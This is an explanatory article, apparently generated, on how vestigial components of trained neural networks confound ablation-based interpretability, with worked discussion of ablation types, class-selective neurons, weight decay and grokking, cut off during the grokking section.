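# How Vestigial Components Mislead Ablation Studies of Trained Neural Networks

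## What is a vestigial component, and what does ablation measure?

A vestigial component of a neural network is a part that contributed to the network's behaviour earlier in training and is still visible in the finished network, but no longer contributes. Biologists use the same word for structures such as the eyes of cavefish. A component here is anything a researcher can remove or replace on its own, from a single weight or neuron to a whole layer. Vestigial components matter to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because its standard experiment is ablation, in which a researcher removes a component, runs the network again and looks at what changed. A researcher who judges a component by its appearance can mistake a vestigial one for a working one. If removing a component changes nothing, it may be vestigial, but it may also be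 a spare, or one of two components doing the same job.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as traffic on a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. If $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, then

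$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The stream does no processing itself; at any depth it is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the last sum into logits, one score for each possible next token.

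Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, and uses it to add a transformed mixture of their contents to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are summed. MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each neuron in them adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation on the given input. Ablation is convenient in this architecture because removing a head or a neuron only requires deleting one term from a sum.

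Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each lowering the network's prediction error (its loss) on a batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out some behaviour. A circuit attribution is a claim that a particular set carries out a behaviour, with a share of the credit assigned to each member.

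The best-known circuit contains an induction head, which, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", raises the score of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains this as the work of two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each position. The later one, the induction head itself, uses that information to find the token that followed "cat" last time, and copies it. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by feeding the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and checking whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score. The attention part of this test is a structural score, which measures what a component looks like without removing it. To test separately whether the model predicts worse without a head, the group ran more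 than 50,000 head ablations on 34 transformers over the course of training.

### Removing a part means replacing it

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, liken ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer a brain region's function from what goes wrong after it is damaged. The comparison is a little misleading because a component's output is a term in a sum, so ablation has to replace it with some other value. The choice of that value matters a great deal.

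Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the options. Write $A(x)$ for the component's output on input $x$. Zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average of $A$ over many inputs, and resample ablation with $A(x')$, the output on some other input drawn at random. The effect is the difference in loss,

$$\Delta = \text{loss(ablated network)} - \text{loss(intact network)}.$$

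All three replacements remove the component's information specific to $x$. They can also cause a second kind of damage, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The replacement value may make the later layers treat $x$ as a different input, or it may be so inconsistent with the rest of the stream that the later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

To see how much of a typical $\Delta$ is spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least harm. They tested the small language model GPT-2 on the well-studied task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the least harmful constant had only 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. Since this constant holds no information about the input, the extra effect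 of the other methods must be spoofing. A large ablation effect can therefore greatly overstate what a component does.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a case where different types of ablation give conflicting results. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the selected neurons their average values from other capital questions, or their values from one other question, also did almost nothing. Their activations hardly varied, with a median deviation of 0.12 against a median size of 2.53. The answer depends on the nearly constant contribution of these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about particular capitals.

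Those neurons contribute under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because zero ablation removes a component's entire output, while mean ablation removes only its variation across inputs. A component that has lost its input-dependent job but still supplies a constant would count as working under zero ablation and as vestigial under mean ablation, so a claim that a component is vestigial has to state which replacement was used.

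### Direct effect and total effect

A second choice is whether to let the rest of the network react to the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguish direct effects from total effects, a distinction borrowed from causal inference. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the network's output without passing through later components. In a transformer, researchers can compute it by applying the unembedding to the component's output alone, with the final normalisation held fixed. The total effect is the change in the network's output when a researcher replaces the component's output and lets every later layer recompute.

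The earlier head of the induction pair can have a large total effect with little direct effect, because its output is useful to the later head. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation should also disrupt later computation. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, they found that the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, because later layers changed their own outputs and partly compensated for the ablation (self-repair). The two effects can also be close. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that promote the next item in an ordered series, attributes 33% of one loss-reduction measure to succession by direct effect and 30% by total effect, both under resample ablation, and 27% by total effect under mean ablation.

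A total effect near zero is not enough to show that a component is vestigial. If its direct effect is large, the component still contributes to the output, and other parts of the network compensate when it is ablated.

### What a null result licenses

If ablating a component changes nothing, the researcher can conclude that the behaviour does not depend on that component when the rest of the network is intact, and only for the inputs, metric and replacement used. This is a much weaker claim than saying the component has no function.

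Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Because the bottle still breaks when either rock is removed, an investigator who tests one rock at a time would have to conclude that neither broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, one cause keeps another from acting, and the second has an effect only once the first is removed. Mueller notes that researchers have already found preemption in language models, in the form of backup components. When he wrote, no one had documented strict overdetermination in large language models. He thinks the effects of parallel causes in a network will more often add up, in which case removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

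The remedy is set ablation, which removes several components together, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with group size. Yavuz could test every subset of a 12-neuron group because there are only 4,096, whereas a 40-neuron group has about a trillion.

A null result is also limited to the inputs tested. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules gave the same answer on all the training data. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing marks, and the other requires the marks to nest properly. The researchers then used strings on which the rules disagree to test which one each model had learned. Forcing every attention head to spread its attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. The same ablation had substantial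 effects on the unfamiliar strings, and these were only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effects on familiar ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a negative ablation result is "weak evidence against a proposed mechanism".

A few of Li and colleagues' one-layer models scored almost perfectly on familiar strings but judged unfamiliar ones by the first symbol alone. The researchers suspect a vestigial circuit that the models had learned to suppress only on familiar data. Consistent with this explanation, other one-layer models often went through a phase earlier in training that looked like the first-symbol rule. The explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody has isolated the circuit. If it is right, a component can be vestigial on one kind of input and still determine the model's output on another.

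Ablating the finished network also cannot show that a component was never needed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, observe that removing a neuron after training tests only a network that was trained with that neuron present. Finding out how the network would have developed without it requires a different experiment.

### Three conditions, two of them testable at the end

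The definition can now take a more exact form. Let $E_t(c)$ be the ablation effect of component $c$ at checkpoint $t$, and $S_t(c)$ its structural score. Relative to a stated behaviour, set of inputs and type of ablation, $c$ is vestigial at the end of training, time $T$, if

1. $E_t(c)$ was clearly above zero at some earlier $t$ (it once contributed);
2. $S_T(c)$ is still high (it remains visible);
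3. $E_T(c)$ is about zero, alone and in combination with the components that could be covering for it (it no longer contributes).

The finished network yields only $S_T$ and $E_T$. Any test on it is a function of the final weights, so two training runs that reached the same weights by different routes would give identical results, even if the component had been useful for a while in only one of them. The first condition therefore needs evidence from training.

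Several other things produce the same final readings. A component may be a side effect of learning something else and never have had a function, which Li and colleagues call a spandrel. A possible example in their parentheses models is a type of attention head that tracks nesting. These heads are common in models that follow the nesting rule, but ablating them *improved* those models' accuracy on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues rejected the reading of these heads as leftovers that get in the way, because the heads appeared more often under weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights and that they expect to remove leftovers. They conjecture that the heads are spandrels, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar data. Their argument against leftovers is sensible but indirect, since the first condition concerns the heads' effect at earlier checkpoints.

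### Saphra's essay and the evolutionary comparison

The idea comes from *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay Naomi Saphra published in The Gradient in 2023. The title refers to methods that look only at a network's final state and ignore how it developed. Saphra begins with an example from biology. Europeans once thought a bird that raised a cuckoo's chick was a gracious host, and only the evolutionary history shows that the bird is being tricked. Saphra argues that explanations of trained networks risk the same kind of mistake, because an interpretable structure may not be a working part. It may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone, or be a by-product, like junk DNA. It may also have been a precondition for something that developed later, as light sensing was for the complex eye.

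Saphra expects vestigial components because networks behave so differently early and late in training. Early on, language models resemble n-gram models, which predict from the last few words, and they exhibit linguistic patterns only later. Saphra argues only that vestigial components are plausible, and does not check any particular component against the three conditions. The essay recommends running the same analysis on several checkpoints. Saphra also grants that causal claims still require interventions, and that some simple claims about a finished network don't require studying its history.

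Saphra restated the idea for a wider public in a September 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line about evolution, Saphra said, "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the standard training algorithm. The interview's example was neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, such as cats. Asked why ablation after training is not sufficient, Saphra replied that a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may simply interact strongly with everything else. The interview also used "vestigial" more loosely, for any property that developed early and is not important in the end, whether or not it was ever useful.

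Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to the whole field in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They propose that researchers treat a model as a snapshot of a process and ask why training produced it. Their example of a "vestigial remnant of early training" is the same class-selective neurons. They add that a mechanism can stay much the same across checkpoints while the neurons that take part in it keep changing. A neuron can therefore stop contributing to a mechanism without any visible change in what the network does. Saphra is an author on both this paper and the parentheses study, so the term's spread so far owes much to one researcher.

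The biological comparison holds best on the need to know a component's history before calling it vestigial. In *On The Origin of Species*, Darwin refused to call a poorly developed but useful organ rudimentary without reason to suppose that it had once been more developed, because it might instead be "nascent", or still developing. A weak attention head in a half-trained network poses the same problem. In a passage reproduced on Darwin Online, Darwin also compared rudimentary organs to letters that are still in a word's spelling but no longer pronounced. Such letters are useless in pronunciation but help trace the word's origin.

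The comparison is weaker on mechanism, and Saphra says that gradient descent is not literally biological evolution. Natural selection acts on populations that reproduce, while gradient descent alters a single network by computing which direction to move each weight to lower the loss. A vestigial component remains in the same network that once used it, so it is more like a structure that an embryo needs and an adult keeps than like the eyes of a cavefish. Biologists also use the word "vestigial" more loosely. The tailbone still anchors pelvic muscles and emus use their wings for balance when they run, so Saphra's own example would fail the third condition above.

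A machine learning researcher can have much better evidence than a biologist, who has to reconstruct an ancestor from fossils and living relatives. A researcher with a network's checkpoints can load an earlier one, ablate the same head in it and measure $E_t$, or train the network again from another random start. Few outsiders can do this with the largest models. Saphra told Quanta that companies that open up some of a proprietary model's internals rarely share its intermediate checkpoints.

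## What shows that trained networks contain leftovers?

The most complete attempt to document leftovers concerns Saphra's example, class-selective neurons in image classifiers. Researchers have measured the neurons' selectivity throughout training, ablated them at each stage, and penalised networks for developing selectivity. The results are reasonable evidence that something is left over from early training, but it is probably the neurons' preference for a class. The neurons themselves may still have other functions.

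### Neurons that networks seem not to need

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective neurons are also the most important. They scored each neuron with an index adapted from neuroscience,

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}},$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{rest}$ is its average over all the other classes. (Later studies add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The index runs from 0, for no preference, to 1, for a neuron that responds to a single class. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, and there the "neuron" is the filter's whole output, or channel.

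Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero and measured how much the loss rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, removing highly selective channels was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

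The group used zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2. This is probably because neurons in these networks never output negative numbers and often output exactly zero, so later layers often received zeros during training.

Overall accuracy can hide what a specialised neuron does. Suppose a neuron responds to only one of 1,000 equally common classes. It already outputs zero on every other picture, so zeroing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, however much it contributes to its own class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found this pattern when they removed single units in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on a subset of classes fell significantly.

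Pooling different layers can also mislead. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ablated neurons in growing sets. Selectivity again failed to predict damage when they ranked all the neurons in a network together, but it did predict damage when they ranked each layer separately, at least in networks with the common ReLU activation function. This is Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group disappears once the groups are combined. Selectivity tends to rise with depth while the damage from ablation tends to fall, which is enough to produce the paradox. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also analysed their convolutional networks layer by layer and still found no positive relationship.

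The index also ignores how active a neuron is, so a channel that averages 0.009 on cats and 0.003 elsewhere scores 0.5 as well. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 equal groups by selectivity and average activity, then zeroed one group at a time. In all four networks, zeroing the units that were both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. Ranking by selectivity alone mixes these units with ones that hardly matter.

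Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to learn selectivity at all, by changing the training objective to

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index across the network, leaving out the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. With $\alpha = -1$, an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet became less selective (0.22 instead of 0.35) and more accurate (53.6% instead of 51.6%). A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% in accuracy when the penalty cut its selectivity by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

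Such a network could still encode class preferences in combinations of neurons, which the index would not detect. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, although the last two convolutional layers hardly changed. Image classifiers seem to learn more class selectivity than they need, but these results don't explain why they learn it at all.

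### Tracking selectivity through training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Morcos and Leavitt, propose that class selectivity is useful at the start of training and then remains as a vestige. They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starts for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and calculated every channel's class-selectivity index at each epoch. A ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network with four successive modules, which the paper numbers 4 to 7. Skip connections add the input of each block of layers to that block's output, much like a transformer's residual stream.

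Average selectivity jumped in all four modules (4 to 7) during the first epoch. Checkpoints saved during that epoch show that the jump happened in roughly the first fifth of it. In modules 4 to 6, selectivity then fell quickly over three to five epochs and levelled off at about 0.4 in module 6 and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. In module 7, which is closest to the output, it stayed near 0.7. This selectivity persisted even though the networks were trained with weight decay.

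Next, Ranadive and colleagues tested how much the selective channels mattered at different epochs. Working on one module at a time, they zeroed more and more channels, either starting with the most selective or in random order. They rescaled accuracy at each epoch to compare half-trained networks with finished ones, and summarised each run by the area under its accuracy curve, where a smaller area means more damage. In modules 4 and 6, removing selective channels first did the most damage early in training and less later on. Random ablation did about the same damage throughout, which rules out the possibility that young networks are simply more fragile.

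To explain the early rise, the group compared layers using centred kernel alignment. This method measures how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of pictures, does the same for another layer, and calculates how well the two sets of similarities agree. Module 4 agreed closely with module 7 and with the output layer for the first few epochs, and much less after that. Ranadive and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is almost linear early in training, so its many layers do little more than one layer could. They speculate that all the layers learn crude class detectors together during this period, with later layers relying on those in earlier ones. The explanation is plausible, but skip connections that pass the input along mostly unchanged would also make early and late layers similar, whether or not the later layers used any class detectors.

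The ablation results are weaker evidence than the word "vestigial" suggests. In modules 4 to 6, ablating selective channels did less damage than ablating random channels from the same module at every epoch, including the earliest. The selective channels' contribution fell over training, but it was below average from the start. The fall was weak in module 5. In module 7, selective channels mattered more than random ones throughout training, as one would expect so close to the output.

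The early and late results may also concern different channels. Ranadive and colleagues recalculated the index at each epoch and ablated channels in order of selectivity, but they do not report following individual channels. The most selective tenth of a module at epoch 1 could be largely different from the most selective tenth at epoch 90. The curves would then show that highly selective channels matter less late in training than early on, without showing that any particular channel had lost its function. The activity problem from Hayne and colleagues' study also applies. If the top of the late ranking contains more channels that are selective but barely active, ablating them would do little damage for that reason alone.

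### Suppressing selectivity during training

To test whether the early rise in selectivity is useful, Ranadive and colleagues applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty only to modules 4 to 6, with a strength of $\alpha = -20$, and varied when it started and stopped. For the main comparison, they trained five networks per condition for 20 epochs.

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
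| From epoch 0 onward | Much worse, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Close to a network with no penalty |
| First four epochs only | Worse at first, recovered by epoch 20 |

The contrast between starting the penalty at epoch 0 and starting it at epoch 1 is the strongest evidence in the study. It suggests that any benefit selectivity has for training comes within the first epoch. After that, a network can lose most of its selectivity in these modules and still classify images almost as well. Starting at epoch 0 made little difference with a penalty of $\alpha = -1$ but clearly hurt performance at $-5$ and beyond.

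Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is "essential to successful training", but some of their networks trained under the penalty for four epochs, which covers the whole period when selectivity normally peaks, and still caught up once it ended. Lasting damage occurred only when the penalty began at the start *and* stayed on. A better reading is that selectivity helps a network get started, and that this can happen late if necessary. Ranadive and colleagues do not report whether selectivity rose late in the networks that recovered, though that would help test this reading.

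The harm from an early penalty may also have little to do with selectivity in particular. A network that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes has a classification loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. At an average selectivity of 0.3, the penalty adds another 6, so the two terms are similar in size before the network has learned anything. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also lowered accuracy, and pushing selectivity in either direction made networks predict a few classes too often early on. The paper lacks a useful control, which would apply an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property from epoch 0. Networks tolerated the same strength of penalty when it began at epoch 1, but they had already had an epoch of normal learning.

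In the smaller networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7, yet penalising it from epoch 0 still did more harm than penalising it from epoch 5. If the extra harm came from losing the early rise, all of it would have to come from module 6, the only penalised module where selectivity rose early.

Ranadive and colleagues also report that their networks tolerated a much stronger penalty than Leavitt and Morcos's did, as long as it started late in training. Timing probably explains part of the difference. But Leavitt and Morcos also penalised the late layers, while Ranadive and colleagues exempted module 7, which they say let them use stronger penalties.

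### The neuron and its preference

How well this case meets the three conditions for a vestigial component depends on whether the candidate is the neuron or its selectivity.

The evidence does not show that selective neurons are leftovers. Selective channels are still visible at the end of training, and as a group they contributed more at the start, but nobody has shown that particular channels went from useful to useless. Removing selective channels from a finished network still does harm, though less than removing random ones. Zhou and colleagues found that single units still matter to some classes, and Hayne and colleagues found that the selective units that are also highly active matter a great deal.

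The case that selectivity itself is a leftover is stronger. A channel with an index of 0.5 still responds to other classes, on average a third as strongly as to its preferred class. It may carry information about edges or textures that later layers use for many classes. Its preference for one class could therefore be an unused remnant of the first epoch even if the network still uses the channel. The selectivity penalty can test the preference separately because it reduces only the preference and leaves the channel in place, whereas ablation removes everything the channel does.

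But penalising a property during training tests whether a network needs it, since the network is free to learn another solution, whereas ablating part of a finished network tests whether the network uses that part. A network might use class selectivity whenever it is available, yet perform equally well when a penalty removes it. It might also need selectivity during the first epoch and never use it again, which is what Ranadive and colleagues believe happens.

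The results support the claim that these modules do not need much selectivity after the first epoch, but they don't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 has stopped using it. Testing that would require removing only the class preference from a finished network's channels and measuring accuracy without retraining. The paper reports no such test, so the third condition remains unproven even for selectivity. Class-selective neurons are the standard example of a vestige in trained networks, and a researcher who cites them should say that the vestige is the selectivity rather than the neurons themselves, and that the evidence for its disuse is indirect.

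### Evidence from other networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment since Ranadive and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Few researchers could find a similar case by chance because, as Biderman and colleagues note, most circuit analysis examines a single model and often a single checkpoint.

Other work on image models shows that what a network relies on changes during training. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) compares 10,000 features of a ResNet-50 at epochs 1 and 90. By the end of training, the features that mattered most to the output tended to be simple, but there was no such tendency at epoch 1. This fits the idea that a network's early solution differs from its final one, but it doesn't particularly support the theory that the early solution consists of crude shortcuts.

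*IRIS* (2026) tracks a different kind of selectivity, for edge orientation, across the public checkpoints of a large vision transformer. The early layers acquired it very early in training and kept it, while the deeper layers gradually lost it. The deeper layers resemble modules 4 to 6 of the ResNets in that a property present early on faded later. A structural score can't show whether the orientation selectivity that remains in these layers still does anything.

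In language models, selective neurons often do affect the output. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies 5,228 neurons related to grammar in a 32-layer model, about 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, against 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that ablating neurons selective for Chinese hurt predictions of Chinese text more than predictions of English text in all 17 models tested. The selection method explains part of this result. It multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient, an estimate of how much the output depends on the neuron, so it favoured neurons that affect the output, whereas the selectivity index measures only what a neuron responds to. Most of the paper's more specific findings, about which language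 was localised and how cleanly, changed when the researchers used a different measure of importance.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) offers a closer match to the ResNet puzzle. The study ablated neurons selective for the "agent" of a sentence, whoever performs the action, and measured how well the model then identified agents. Performance fell by 2.9% and 1.9% in the two smallest models but rose by 1.9% and 14.4% in two larger ones. These figures come from single fine-tuning runs, although repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia models showed a similar weakening of the effect. Neurons that look specialised for a task but impair it are obvious candidates for leftovers, although the study compares models of different sizes and so doesn't show that the neurons were ever useful in the larger ones. It suggests redundant or interfering representations as the cause.

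A component that forms early in training is not necessarily a leftover. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks features, which are patterns that a separate tool extracts from a model's activations, across training checkpoints. Some features that formed in the opening phase persisted throughout training and came to carry a disproportionate share of the model's representations, while many later ones carried far less. In the closest language-model parallel to Ranadive and colleagues' work, researchers ablated German-detecting neurons at successive checkpoints.

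## Why does training leave unused parts in place?

Gradient descent changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the loss. It shrinks or redirects a component that starts to do harm, but if a component merely stops affecting the loss, its gradient falls to zero and nothing in the loss removes it. Weight decay can still shrink it, since most training recipes apply decay to most weights at every step. Whether a harmless leftover survives therefore depends largely on how strong the decay is and how long it has had to act.

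### How fast an idle weight shrinks

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and applies the decay separately ("decoupled" weight decay). Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, write the update for a single weight as

$$w_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the decay strength and $u_t$ the rescaled gradient. An idle weight has $u_t = 0$, so each step just multiplies it by $1-\eta_t\lambda$. Since $1-x \approx e^{-x}$ for small $x$, after $T$ steps

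$$w_T = w_0\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx w_0\,\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\Big).$$

This is the form that PyTorch uses. The original AdamW paper defined $\lambda$ differently, so a published value may need converting first.

An attention head's contribution to the residual stream shrinks twice as fast. The head passes its input through a value matrix $W_V$ and then an output matrix $W_O$. If both shrink to a fraction $s$, their product shrinks to $s^2$. The same applies to the query and key matrices, whose product determines the attention pattern, so an idle head's pattern also flattens towards uniform attention. (Some models normalise queries and keys, which prevents this.)

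| Learning rate | Decay | Idle steps | Weight left | Head's effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.0004 | 0.1 | 200,000 | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

The last row is close to a real case. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches Between a Language Model*, give the settings of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained for 1.9 million steps with a weight decay of 0.1. Its learning rate peaked at 0.0004 and was still at 97% of that peak at step 300,000. A head that became idle at step 100,000 would have been practically gone by step 300,000. But the learning rate ended at 19% of its peak, so a head that became idle 25,000 steps before the end would have kept about 83% of each weight and 69% of its effect. Leftovers should therefore be most common among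 components that lost their function late in training.

Unused parts should also last longer in models with weak weight decay. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a run of the small model Pythia-70M with a decay of 0.01, compared with the usual 0.1 for language models. At a constant learning rate of 0.001, an idle weight would take 100,000 steps to fall to 37% of its original size. In the run itself, the learning rate started falling after step 1,430, so the formula has to use the sum of $\eta\lambda$ over the whole schedule. *Straight to Zero* (2025) makes the related point that the current value of $\eta\lambda$ does not determine how much early updates still contribute to a weight.

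*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean test of the formula, because a token that never occurs in training gives its input vector no gradient. In OLMoE, another open model, the paper reports 251 vectors close to zero, and none of their tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. The formula predicts shrinkage by a factor of $e^{-26}$ to $e^{-27}$ over the run. The lengths of 250 of the 251 vectors lay between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, which matches. These vectors are not vestigial, since they never had a function, but an idle leftover would shrink by the same formula.

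The formula overestimates how long forgetting takes when other learning can overwrite the same weights. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that language models forgot test questions seen in training faster than cumulative weight decay predicted, and forgot them even without weight decay.

### Momentum, coupled decay and normalisation

Image classifiers usually train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which keeps a running total of past steps and carries over a fraction $\alpha$ of it each time. In the standard implementation, the decay term enters this total along with the gradient, so it acts $1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots = 1/(1-\alpha)$ times. The fraction left is then

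$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\sum_t \eta_t\Big).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and momentum $\alpha = 0.9$, an unused weight keeps 37% of its original value after 10,000 steps. Without the correction for momentum, the estimate would be 90%.

Adam with L2 regularisation, an older alternative to AdamW, shrinks idle parts much more aggressively. It adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling, so a neuron with a tiny gradient still takes full-size steps, and most of each step shrinks it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno et al., 2026) compares the two optimisers in a 30-million-parameter language model, counting an MLP unit as nearly unused if its outgoing weights are less than a tenth of the average size in its layer. Adam with L2 left 24% of units nearly unused, compared with 0.9% for AdamW.

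Normalisation layers complicate the link between a weight's size and its effect. They rescale activations to a standard size, so if one directly follows a weight matrix, halving every weight changes nothing downstream. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) explain in *Rotational Equilibrium* that the type of normalisation layer determines which groups of weights can be rescaled without effect. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, rescales each neuron separately, so a single neuron's weights can shrink while its output stays the same size. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales a whole layer together, so if one neuron's weights shrink more than its neighbours', its share of the output still falls.

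*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) shows that the same weight decay shrank the norms of two layers protected by normalisation much more than that of an unprotected output layer. In a convolutional network, a leftover channel could therefore keep its full output after losing most of its incoming weight. This may have helped class selectivity survive 90 epochs of weight decay in the ResNet-50s.

The protection is incomplete because normalisation layers usually learn a multiplier for each neuron, called a gain, which can also decay. Sager and colleagues trained small networks using Adam with L2 and counted the nearly unused neurons in a layer of 256. Without normalisation, there were 81. Batch normalisation reduced this to 42, but layer normalisation raised it to 164, and they traced the increase to the decaying gains. Many training recipes exempt gains from decay, and OLMo 2 exempts its input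 embeddings, so decay can't remove leftovers from those parameters however long training lasts.

### Grokking: a leftover that does get removed

The best-documented case of training removing an old mechanism is grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later learns to handle new cases. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, ten times the usual value for language models.

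By analysing the weights, the group worked out the final network's method. It represents each number as a set of angles, adds the angles by trigonometric identities, and scores each candidate answer $c$ with a sum of waves,

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

over just five "key" frequencies $k$. The correct answer is where all the waves peak together. A memorised table of answers has no such regularity and spreads over many frequencies, so the researchers could separate the two mechanisms by filtering the network's output.

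They did this with two measurements at each stage of training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the output. It is low if the trigonometric mechanism can do the task by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing the key frequencies. It is low if memorisation can still produce the training answers, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric mechanism.

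| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell; restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall; training and test loss hardly moved |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly dropped, and the total size of the weights fell sharply |

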